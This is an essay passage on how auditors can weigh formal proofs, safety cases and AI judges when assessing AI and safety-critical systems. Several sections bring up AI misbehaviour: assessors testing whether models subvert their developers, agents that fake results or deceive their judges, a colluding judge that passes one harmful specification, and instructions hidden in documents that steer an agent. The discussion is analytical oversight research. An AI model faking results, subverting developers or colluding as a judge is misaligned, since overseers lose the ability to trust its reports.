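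Some engineers thought Charter's side defined proof too narrowly. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, argued that if only machine-checked deductions counted, most of mathematics would be unproved. That is a fair point about mathematics, but a customer needed to know which links were proved and which were only simulated. The ministry's interim standard for safety-critical software, also from 1991, addressed this by distinguishing a "formal proof", which spelled out every logical step, from a "rigorous argument", which outlined how such a proof would go.

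### When a proof may replace a test

Aviation now has detailed rules on this. Regulators accept DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. It sorts software into five levels, from E, where a failure wouldn't affect safety, to A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft. Higher levels require more evidence.

Most of this evidence traditionally comes from reviews and tests. To test the infusion filter, an engineer might try proposed rates of −4, 12, 30, 31 and 500. The engineer would also measure which parts of the code the tests ran. A part that no test reaches may be unnecessary, or may serve a requirement that nobody wrote down.

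A supplement called DO-333 allows a proof to replace many of these tests if the developer meets certain conditions:

- The specification and the model are in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning.
- The method of proof is sound, and the developer explains why.
- The developer states and justifies every assumption.
- If the proof is about source code, the developer shows that the property also holds for the compiled program.

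A proof doesn't run the program, so the developer needs another way to find code that shouldn't be there. DO-333 calls for evidence that the requirements are complete, that data flows only where it should, and that the program contains no unnecessary code. The developer must still run some tests on the real aircraft computer, because a proof about a program can't show that the program works with the hardware.

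Airbus replaced some tests of individual routines on the A380 with proofs before DO-333 existed, as Yannick Moy and colleagues describe in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013). So regulators have long been willing to accept proofs in place of tests.

Auditors also want evidence about the tool. Under another supplement, DO-330, a developer must qualify any tool that replaces or automates a required step, unless somebody checks the tool's output. The effort depends on what the tool could do wrong. A tool that generates flight code could insert a fault, so at level A it needs the strictest of five grades, whereas a verifier can only miss a fault and gets one of the two lowest. The developer has to state what the tool should do and show, largely by testing, that it does so under the conditions in which it is used, but doesn't have to prove a verifier correct.

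The exception for checked output fits certificates well. If a large solver produces a certificate and a small program checks it, the developer can reasonably argue that only the small program needs qualification.

DO-178C is much harder to apply to a neural network than to conventional software. Developers who follow it trace each piece of code to a requirement, but a single weight in a network has no requirement of its own. For now, the standard's guidance on proof is most useful for the conventional software around an AI system.

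### The top grade for security

Buyers of security products face a similar problem, since few could evaluate a product themselves. Dykstra describes the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying such products, as a substitute for understanding a complex product, which no buyer could do alone. At EAL7, the highest of the scheme's seven assurance levels, the developer must provide a formal model of the security policy and a formal description of the design, and prove that the two correspond. An independent laboratory then examines the evidence, tests the product and tries to break into it.

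EAL7, the top grade in the Common Criteria scheme, doesn't require a proof about the code itself, so the proof of the seL4 kernel, which covers the code, goes further in that respect. Few products have reached EAL7, and several that have are data diodes, simple devices that let information flow in only one direction.

A security certificate's grade describes how thoroughly evaluators checked a set of claims, not how ambitious the claims were. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate at level 4. Jonathan Shapiro, then at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the requirements behind it assumed that users weren't hostile and protected only against casual or accidental attempts to break in. The certificate was correct, but connecting the computer to the internet violated its assumptions. An auditor who receives a proof about an AI system should therefore read the assumptions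 before the grade or the theorem.

### A safety case for the infusion filter

An auditor can consider a proof alongside the other evidence in a safety case, which is a kind of structured argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. Many people divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is something such as a test result or a proof, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

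Suppose the hospital from the earlier example wants to claim that its pump never gives a patient more than 80 micrograms of propofol per kilogram of body weight per minute. (The limit is invented for this example.) The machine-checked theorem says only that the filter's output is at most 30. To get from one to the other, someone has to bring in the drug's concentration and the patient's weight, w. At 10 milligrams per millilitre, 30 millilitres per hour delivers 300,000 micrograms per hour, or 5,000 per minute. The dose is therefore at most

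5,000 / w micrograms per kilogram per minute

This is no more than 80 only if w is at least 62.5 kilograms. The theorem is the same for every patient, but it supports the hospital's claim only for those who weigh at least that much. The safety case should therefore either exclude lighter patients or use a different filter. A cap of 0.48w millilitres per hour would keep the dose within the limit at any weight, and would allow 24 millilitres per hour for a 50-kilogram patient. But the claim would then depend on staff entering the right weight.

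The table shows the rest of the case, using the original cap of 30.

| Claim | Evidence | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's output is at most 30 for every real number | Machine-checked proof | Rerun the proof checker |
| The compiled program also keeps to 30, even for "not a number" | Proof about the binary | Rerun the checker, then judge whether the processor model is right |
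| This pump runs that program | Hash recorded at start-up | Recalculate the hash |
| The pump reads the output as millilitres per hour | Design documents and measured flow | Repeat the measurement |
| Every route to the patient passes through the filter | Drawings and fault analysis | Inspect the pump and judge whether the list of routes is complete |
| The bag holds the usual concentration, and the patient weighs at least 62.5 kilograms | Ward procedures and records | Sample the records and watch staff at work |
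| 80 micrograms is an acceptable limit | Clinical studies and doctors' advice | Medical judgement |

An auditor could replay the first row in seconds. The second row is mostly mechanical, and the hash check in the third is as mechanical as the first. For the rows below, the auditor has to look at the pump, the ward and the patients. Checking the arithmetic that led to 62.5 in a proof assistant would rule out a calculation error. The last two rows would remain, because the concentration, the weight and the limit would be assumptions in the theorem.

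Even if every row is true, the pump may still be unsafe. The top claim covers only overdoses, so a pump that delivers nothing satisfies it. To claim that the pump is acceptably safe, the hospital would need a list of everything that could go wrong, including interruptions, air in the tube and a dose that is within the limit but too high for this patient. It would also need a reason to think the list is complete, and no proof can supply one.

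Safety cases can also be flawed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and left many hazards unresolved, partly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has argued that safety cases invite this mistake, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. A proof may make the problem worse, because it is the most impressive row of the table but gives no information about the weakest row.

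### What published AI safety cases contain

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, from a list they compiled in August 2025. They classified about 14 under formal evidence, such as theorem proving or model checking, and about 42 under tests, user studies and attempts to provoke failures. Many of the studies propose methods or templates, so these numbers don't measure how often companies use proofs.

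Their conditions for good formal evidence are similar to aviation's. The proofs must be sound, somebody must have qualified the tools, and the verified model must correspond to the implemented system. An auditor should also be able to trace the assumptions and check whether the proofs cover the critical properties.

Proofs fit some safety claims much better than others. Lee and colleagues distinguish claims about the controls around a system from claims about the system itself. "The system can run only approved tools" is a claim about controls, and an engineer could prove that the permission software enforces this. "The system refuses harmful requests because of its training" is a claim about the model, and for a large language model the evidence has to come mostly from tests.

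Some arguments look deductive but depend on a premise that nobody has established. One example from the review is the argument that a system follows a company's safety framework, that no system following it poses an unacceptable risk, and that the system's risk is therefore acceptable. A proof assistant would accept this reasoning, but the second premise is a sweeping claim about the framework that still needs to be established.

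The review found three common weaknesses. Many cases claim that a system is no worse than some alternative without showing that the alternative is safe or setting a numerical limit. Many don't say how independent, recent or repeatable their evidence is. And no more than about 10% of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after deployment. For formal evidence, the last weakness matters because an update can leave a proof correct but irrelevant. Dykstra suggests measuring "invalidation latency", or how long people keep relying on a conclusion after an assumption behind it has failed. If a hospital changed its propofol supplier and staff took three weeks to notice that the concentration differed from the one in the table, the latency would be three weeks. The case would have been unsound during that time, even though its theorem was still true.

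### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for how well it does on tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult.

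The documentation should cover training methods that discourage misbehaviour, the sandboxes that contain the model, and live monitoring. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, describes the review that follows. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and assesses the risk independently, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to verify the case. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

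The dissenting report is a sensible answer to Leveson's objection because it gives someone the job of arguing that the system is unsafe. However, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the deployment of a model, inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

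Press accounts of the guidelines don't mention formal proofs, but a few of the proposed safeguards would suit them. One is that the training system pauses a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. Engineers can state that rule precisely and could try to prove that the software obeys it. Another is that nobody can alter the stored records of what the AI agents did. A hash of each day's records, published outside the company, would let an auditor detect later changes. But the pause rule only works if the monitor raises an alert, and a proof about the pause software wouldn't show whether the monitor can recognise new kinds of misbehaviour.

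The company has since proposed a use for computed results too. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, OpenAI suggests that developers show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. It wants to base those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is

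1 / √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4

which is the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they came from internal code. Certified computation could solve this problem, because perplexity is just arithmetic on the probabilities a model gives to a fixed text. A certificate would not make scores from different laboratories comparable, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits is difficult. He also says perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A certified score could show that a model had crossed a threshold, but not that the safeguards for models above it were adequate.

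### What outside assessors can see

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may get access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

Apollo's work shows what such an audit has to establish. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months on four claims:

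- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion don't produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A machine could help check parts of these claims. For the third, hashes could show that Apollo received every record and that nobody had edited them, and a program could search them all. But a person would still have to decide whether an odd sequence of actions was an attempt at subversion, a mistake or a misunderstood instruction. The first claim needs an account of what training rewarded, and the fourth is partly about reasoning that no one has seen yet. It is hard to see how anyone could state any of the four as a theorem at present.

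The agreements also restrict what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect readers' ability to assess its work. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI had already redacted some of METR's findings from an earlier pilot. Readers of such a report can't rerun the assessment, so they have to trust the assessor. Zero-knowledge proofs could help in a few cases, for example by confirming a score without revealing the model, but they can't confirm an assessor's reading of internal documents.

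thezvi also complains that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the access that employees have. Anthropic's agreement with METR in October does promise "employee-like access", but it excludes some categories of information, among them model architectures. This is understandable, since a leak could be very costly. It would be awkward for an auditor who received a proof about a network, however, because the architecture is part of what the proof describes. An auditor who can't see it has no direct way to tell whether the proof is about the right kind of network.

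### What the rules ask for

OpenAI presents the four assessments as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The wording of that commitment leaves the assessor to decide what counts as good evidence.

Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers assess their own systems for most uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. They must keep technical documentation that includes their testing procedures, the metrics they used, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For some biometric systems, an independent body may have to examine the documentation. It can ask for more tests or run its own, and may examine the trained model if other ways of checking have failed.

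The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and document tests that try to make the models misbehave. The European Commission can also evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

These provisions focus on tests and documents and don't mention formal proof. A provider could still submit a proof, and "state of the art" might eventually include verifiers. But the Act has no equivalent of DO-333, which sets out when an aviation auditor can accept a proof in place of a test and what else must come with it. A European assessor who received a proof instead of a test report would have to decide how strong it was as evidence.

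California has focused on openness and on who should do the auditing. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they use outside assessors, but the Act doesn't require an audit. Two bills introduced the same year went further. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and that certification give developers some protection in lawsuits. The bill left much of the choice of standards to those bodies.

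SB 813 would make another dispute like the one over VIPER much more likely, because if a certificate protects a company in court, lawyers for an injured person have a strong reason to ask what it certified. A body that accepted a proof would be wise to publish the theorem, the assumptions and the version of the system with its verdict.

Companies can use different processes for different stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to meet the Californian and European rules. It covers released models and, in some cases, risks from models that OpenAI uses internally. The September guidelines cover training, which happens earlier. An auditor therefore needs to know which stage each piece of evidence covers, because a proof about the training sandbox is of little use once the model has left it.

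More binding rules may follow. In OpenAI's call for regulation, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and promises to support state laws until then. Aviation's experience suggests that such rules should specify what must accompany a proof.

### People who believe the machine

An auditor is supposed to judge what a tool's output means, but people often accept automated advice too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by having students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an automated aid, which was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, they missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students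 without the aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, the students using it followed it about 65% of the time, although the other instruments showed the error.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting a wrong computed result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

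These studies are about aids that give wrong answers, which a good proof checker almost never does. The more likely mistake with a proof is to accept a correct result but believe it covers more than it does, as VIPER's promoters encouraged people to do. The experiments don't measure that mistake directly, but it seems at least as easy to make, because no other evidence contradicts a correct theorem. The auditor has to notice what the theorem leaves out, such as the patient's weight.

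The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably not enough. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice or instructions alone don't prevent it.

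The opposite complaint is that human review slows everything down and catches little. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look legitimate. He proposes that agencies show the oversight works before they rely on it. AI systems also make the delay worse. Dykstra points out that meetings, sign-offs and audits developed at the speed of human work, and that AI agents can produce code, tests and explanations far faster than anyone can review them.

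A proof changes this calculation by reducing how much people have to read. Suppose a careful reviewer gets through 200 lines an hour. The 6.5 million lines of DeepMind's Signal proof would take 32,500 hours, or about 19 years for someone working 1,700 hours a year. The 26,000 lines that people have to trust would take 130 hours. A person's approval of the whole proof would be a formality, and Green's criticism would apply to it. Reading the 26,000 lines is demanding, but a small team could do it in a week or two.

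Responsibility for the verdict also matters. Dykstra notes that when a colleague signs something off, others can question that person, and professional and legal duties apply. An AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless people have arranged for it to, and the same is true when a kernel accepts a proof. Auditors can test whether a human review adds anything by planting a fault in the material, such as a wrong unit in a specification, and seeing whether the reviewer finds it. If reviewers rarely do, their signatures show who is responsible but are poor evidence that the specification is right.

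## Can the remaining human judgement be automated?

Before a hospital relies on the proof about its infusion filter, someone has to choose what to prove, check that the formal text matches that choice, confirm that the assumptions hold on the ward, and decide how much risk is acceptable. An AI system could attempt all four tasks. Researchers have mostly tested AI systems on checking the formal text, because that is the easiest task to score.

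### From requirements to formulas

Autoformalisation is the translation of ordinary language into formal statements and proofs by an AI system. For requirements about the order of events, a common target is linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. Suppose a doctor asks that the pump stop if the patient's blood pressure is low. One translation is

G(low → F stopped)

Here G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F means "now or at some later moment". The formula therefore allows the pump to run for another week before it stops. Replacing F with X, for "at the next step", gives a much stricter rule:

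G(low → X stopped)

Both formulas are grammatical, so a tool that checks only the grammar would accept either.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that its system, Req2LTL, got the grammar right every time and the meaning right 88.4% of the time. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), Newcomb and Ochoa collected 450 formulas from six general-purpose models and concluded that such models are becoming viable assistants for semi-automated work, in which a person still checks the result.

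Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Verus-SpecGym*, asking AI agents to write formal descriptions of the valid inputs and correct outputs for 581 programming-contest problems. They then ran each description on hidden examples, including inputs that contestants had designed to break rivals' programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions passed every example for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Newer models would probably do better.

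Writing a specification for a problem seems to be a different skill from solving it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

In all these tests, somebody had already written the requirement. An AI system could also suggest requirements. For example, after reading ECRI's account of the propofol overdoses, it might propose a limit per kilogram of body weight. Such suggestions could be very useful, because a doctor can often recognise a good requirement without having thought of it. But nobody has a complete list of what a hospital should require, so it is hard to measure what the system left out.

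### Comparing the formula with the request

Another AI model can check whether a formal text matches the original request. But a model that has just read "sort a list" may misread the formal text as describing sorting. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the task between two models. One translates the formal text into English without being given the request, and the other compares that translation with the request.

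In one example, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the formal text required removing the last one. For the array 7, 8, 9, the result had to be 7, 8 instead of 8, 9. The first model described the formal text accurately, and the second detected that it conflicted with the request.

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts. They included many harmless rewrites, so that a judge could not succeed just by noticing that someone had edited the text. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful texts the judge accepted and the percentage of faulty texts it rejected.

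| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Two models, with separate translation | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Most of the improvement came from accepting more faithful texts. On Lean, the two-model method rejected 88.4% of the faulty statements, compared with 95.9% for the single model with the list, and this lower rejection rate is worse for safety. A stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 91.4 to 94.8 when it was given both texts directly, so the separate translation may matter less as models improve.

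These tests used faulty pairs made by deliberately damaging good ones, and models' own mistakes may be harder to spot. In Mathesis, an earlier study cited by Amster and colleagues, people labelled Lean statements written by models. A judge that saw both texts agreed with the human labels better than one that used a translation back into English. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' study, it passed 49 of 191 wrong ones. Even if it had also passed all of the roughly 336 correct ones, about 13% of the specifications it passed would have been wrong.

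In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model formalises a rule, translates the result into English, and formalises that English version. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are logically equivalent. For Texas traffic and wildlife laws, the two versions were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules at first, and for 79% to 95% after automatic repairs.

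Agreement between the two formal versions doesn't prove that either is right. If the first translation drops an "unless" clause, the English version will lack it too, and so will the second formal version. One of the researchers, who read 25 formalised rules without knowing the solver's verdicts, judged 13 of the 14 that had passed to be faithful, but also 8 of the 11 that had failed. The sample is tiny, and Amrollahi and colleagues warn that even rules that pass should not be used in safety-critical systems or safety cases without independent expert review.

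A single verdict also doesn't show where a translation went wrong. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) matches each phrase of the original with a piece of the formal text and records the assumptions behind the match. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) compares an AI judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers who don't know what the judge decided. Its test is well designed because it includes statements the judge rejected as well as ones it accepted, so it can show how many good statements the judge rejected.

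These judges are useful, but they are not proof checkers. *Position* (2026) argues that using a learned judge as the verifier makes soundness probabilistic, and that even strong learned judges make too many false acceptances to keep violations below 1%.

### Rules for AI agents

Developers also use autoformalisation to turn an AI agent's written instructions into rules that software can enforce. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a model writes rules in Amazon's Cedar language. Software checks the rules for grammatical errors and contradictions, and the model revises them after each round of criticism. Ideally, the formal policy would permit exactly the same actions as the written one in every situation, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous.

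Other systems leave some of the checking to people. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model may omit a clause or invent a rule, and requires validation before anyone enforces the result. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes the specification, the program that enforces it, and a proof that the two agree. People only have to check that the specification fits the written policy and that its rules don't conflict. These checks may still be hard for a rule such as "prioritize customer satisfaction".

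Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, use a language model to help check what an agent has done. Their system works in four steps:

1. It breaks the user's request into small factual questions.
2. Ordinary software reads some of the answers, such as prices and dates, from the agent's records. A language model supplies the rest.
3. The system writes the facts and the user's rules as Dafny code.
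4. A solver determines whether the facts satisfy every rule.

In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that, if flying, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The total is $750, so the budget rule holds. The date rule is

check-in date ≥ arrival date

which fails, because the 15th is before the 16th. The system correctly rejects the booking. But the date rule is weaker than the user's request, since it would also accept a hotel stay that started on 20 March. Even this illustration contains a mistranslation, and the solver has no way to detect it.

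Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge, running on Claude Opus 4.5, with the same model asked directly for a verdict. Across three sets of tasks and seven agents, FormalJudge was 5 to 31 percentage points more accurate. It did best at detecting agents that had faked their results, with accuracies of 90% to 97%. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents more than 90% of the time.

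However, "accurate" here means agreeing with a majority vote of three AI models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5. No person supplied the right answers, so the results can't show how often all the models made the same mistake. The proof may also contribute little. By the time the solver runs, the facts are fixed, and an ordinary program could check whether 750 is at most 800. The improvement probably comes mainly from asking small questions.

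Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the steps that rely on a language model. An agent can't use persuasion to make a solver reach a false conclusion, but it might mislead the language model that supplies the solver's facts.

### Watching the assumptions

An AI system could check some assumptions better than people do. If the hospital changed its propofol supplier, a system that read the purchase records could detect a new concentration the same day. But it couldn't detect that a nurse had bypassed the filter unless a sensor or a person recorded it.

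*LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four language models as reviewers of assurance cases, another name for safety cases, using formal review criteria. It concluded that keeping a person involved is crucial.

### Must the chain end with a person?

Even if AI judges became far more accurate, one could argue that a person must always have the last word:

1. A tool's verdict supports a safety claim only if someone or something interprets it.
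2. If a program interprets it, the program produces another output, such as "the specification matches the request".
3. That output also needs interpretation.
4. So only a person can end the chain.

But if every output needs interpretation, a person can't end the chain of interpretation either, because people produce outputs too. If Ana, the hospital engineer, signs a form saying that the specification matches, her manager has to decide what the signature means, including whether she read the whole specification and whether she uses "matches" as he does.

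Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a third premise, that the first two imply it. The Tortoise then asks for a fourth, and so on forever. Philosophers usually conclude that a reasoner must at some point follow a rule instead of stating another one.

A machine can act on a proof checker's output without anyone having to read it. For example, engineers could build a pump that stays locked until a proof checker accepts its software. So the third premise is false for some outputs, and the argument doesn't show that the chain must end with a person.

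People still have a role, because someone decided beforehand that the checker's acceptance was a good enough reason to start the pump. Automation has moved human judgement from each verdict to the decision to rely on the process. One decision can cover thousands of verdicts, but it needs evidence that the process is reliable.

### Trusting a process nobody can follow

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for people to know all of this. A proof of 17 million lines is plausibly opaque in this second sense, although a person could check any single step against Lean's rules. An AI judge's verdict is harder to examine, because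 no published rules define a correct step.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for trust* (2019) that people can gain knowledge from opaque processes. Under their view, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it. They look for evidence of reliability in tests of the program, checks that its results hold after small changes to the model, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

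In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán defends this view against demands for transparency. He considers an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals. Evidence about its reliability could show that nobody should believe its labels, but seeing exactly how it works would not make them true.

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argue more cautiously in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* (2019) that scientists shouldn't give simulations the default trust that people give one another, and should require empirical evidence and good engineering. Their argument counts against extending Burge's view to simulations, but reliabilists can accept most of it because they also ask for such evidence.

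*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) raises a more awkward objection. The process behind any judgement belongs to many types, which may have different success rates. Suppose claimcheck approves a Dafny specification for the infusion filter. It scored 93.1 on Dafny textbook programs and 88.0 on competition problems in Rocq, but nobody has measured it on hospital requirements. Reliabilism doesn't determine which figure applies. An auditor would have to judge which past cases were similar enough to this one, and that is partly a judgement about hospitals.

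### Where a track record runs out

A convincing record takes a lot of work, even for a well-defined type of case. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly approves fewer than 1 in 10,000 specifications requires about 30,000 approvals without a mistake. If an expert needs two hours to establish whether each approval was right, checking them all would take 60,000 hours, or about a year for 35 experts. The developer might have replaced the model by then.

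Some mistakes also stay hidden for years. An AI judge that had approved the specification behind the 2005 Wi-Fi proof would have seemed right until researchers disclosed the KRACK attack twelve years later. If a type of catastrophe has never happened, there are no past cases to test the judge against, and waiting for one is not acceptable.

Human reviewers have no such record for rare catastrophes either, so this problem alone is no reason to prefer them. But an AI judge may also share the errors of the system it judges. If both learned the same wrong meaning of a medical term from the same text, the judge will approve the system's mistake. The judge might even share the system's aims. A judge that aimed to let one harmful specification through could give honest verdicts on all 30,000 test cases, and auditors couldn't tell its record from an honest judge's.

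Dykstra gives two more differences between delegating to software and delegating to colleagues. Anyone who can influence an AI agent's inputs, for example by hiding instructions in a document, may be able to steer its interpretation. And people often admit that they don't know something or ask for help, whereas current AI systems write about as fluently whether or not they have good grounds for what they say. He doesn't claim that delegating to people is safe.

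Auditors can reduce these risks by using judges from different developers and by planting faults to see which ones the judges catch. These measures seem good enough for many ordinary specifications, where people would notice a mistake and could repair the damage. They are much weaker support for letting AI systems alone approve the safeguards on a more capable AI system.

### Choosing the risk

Other reasons to keep people involved don't depend on who is more accurate. Suppose that for every 10,000 patients, lowering the hospital's propofol limit would spare 2 a dangerous drop in blood pressure but leave 30 more awake during a painful procedure. An AI system might estimate both numbers better than any doctor, but choosing a limit also requires judging how bad each outcome is.

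The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that such choices arise even when people seem to be only weighing evidence. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so somebody must decide when it is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. A false-approval rate of 1% might be fine for a photo-sorting program but reckless for a pump.

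An AI system could learn to predict the hospital's choices, perhaps almost perfectly. But if the hospital changed its mind, the prediction would be wrong and the hospital's new choice would stand. The hospital could also let the AI system choose the limit. Accepting whatever limit the system chose would still be the hospital's decision, and patients could reasonably ask who gave the hospital the right to make it.

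Someone must also answer for the decision. If a patient dies, the family may want an explanation, compensation and a change in practice. An AI system might explain what happened, but it can't pay damages or lose a medical licence. Andreas Matthias warned in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it may be unfair to blame anyone for what a learning machine does if its makers and operators couldn't predict its behaviour.

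This doesn't require a person to review every verdict. A hospital or an AI company could accept responsibility in advance for whatever its automated reviewer approves, just as a manufacturer already answers for pumps that no manager has inspected.

### Only a signature

On the opposing view, a person who can't follow the evidence adds only formal approval. If 2% of the specifications that an AI system recommends are faulty, a reviewer who approves all of them leaves 2% faulty, the same as with no review. A reviewer who catches half of the faulty ones and approves the rest leaves about 1%. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), evidence that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone is one sign that their joint results are reliable. If the person doesn't improve the results, the review can't be justified as a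 way to make them more accurate.

The signature may even do harm. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A junior engineer who must approve a million lines of machine-written proof in a few days would be in that position, and the company that set the deadline could say that a human had checked everything.

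This is a strong argument against token reviews, but a weaker one against a reviewer who has the time and authority to refuse, because someone accountable for a decision has a reason to demand evidence they can follow. AI systems can help provide that evidence. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes a tool that finds a concrete case on which two possible translations disagree, then asks the programmer which result is right. For the blood-pressure rule, such a tool could ask a doctor whether the pump may run for another minute after the pressure falls, and the doctor could answer without reading any temporal logic. Liu and colleagues tested the tool with a program in place of the programmer, so real users might make more mistakes.

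*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in readable form which requests an access policy allows, and reports a test of the tool with people. The tool uses a language model to simplify the description, then measures how closely the simplified version matches the policy. If the match is too poor, it shows a more complicated description derived directly from the policy. On the hardest part of reviewing a policy change, the tool raised people's accuracy from 39% to 93%.
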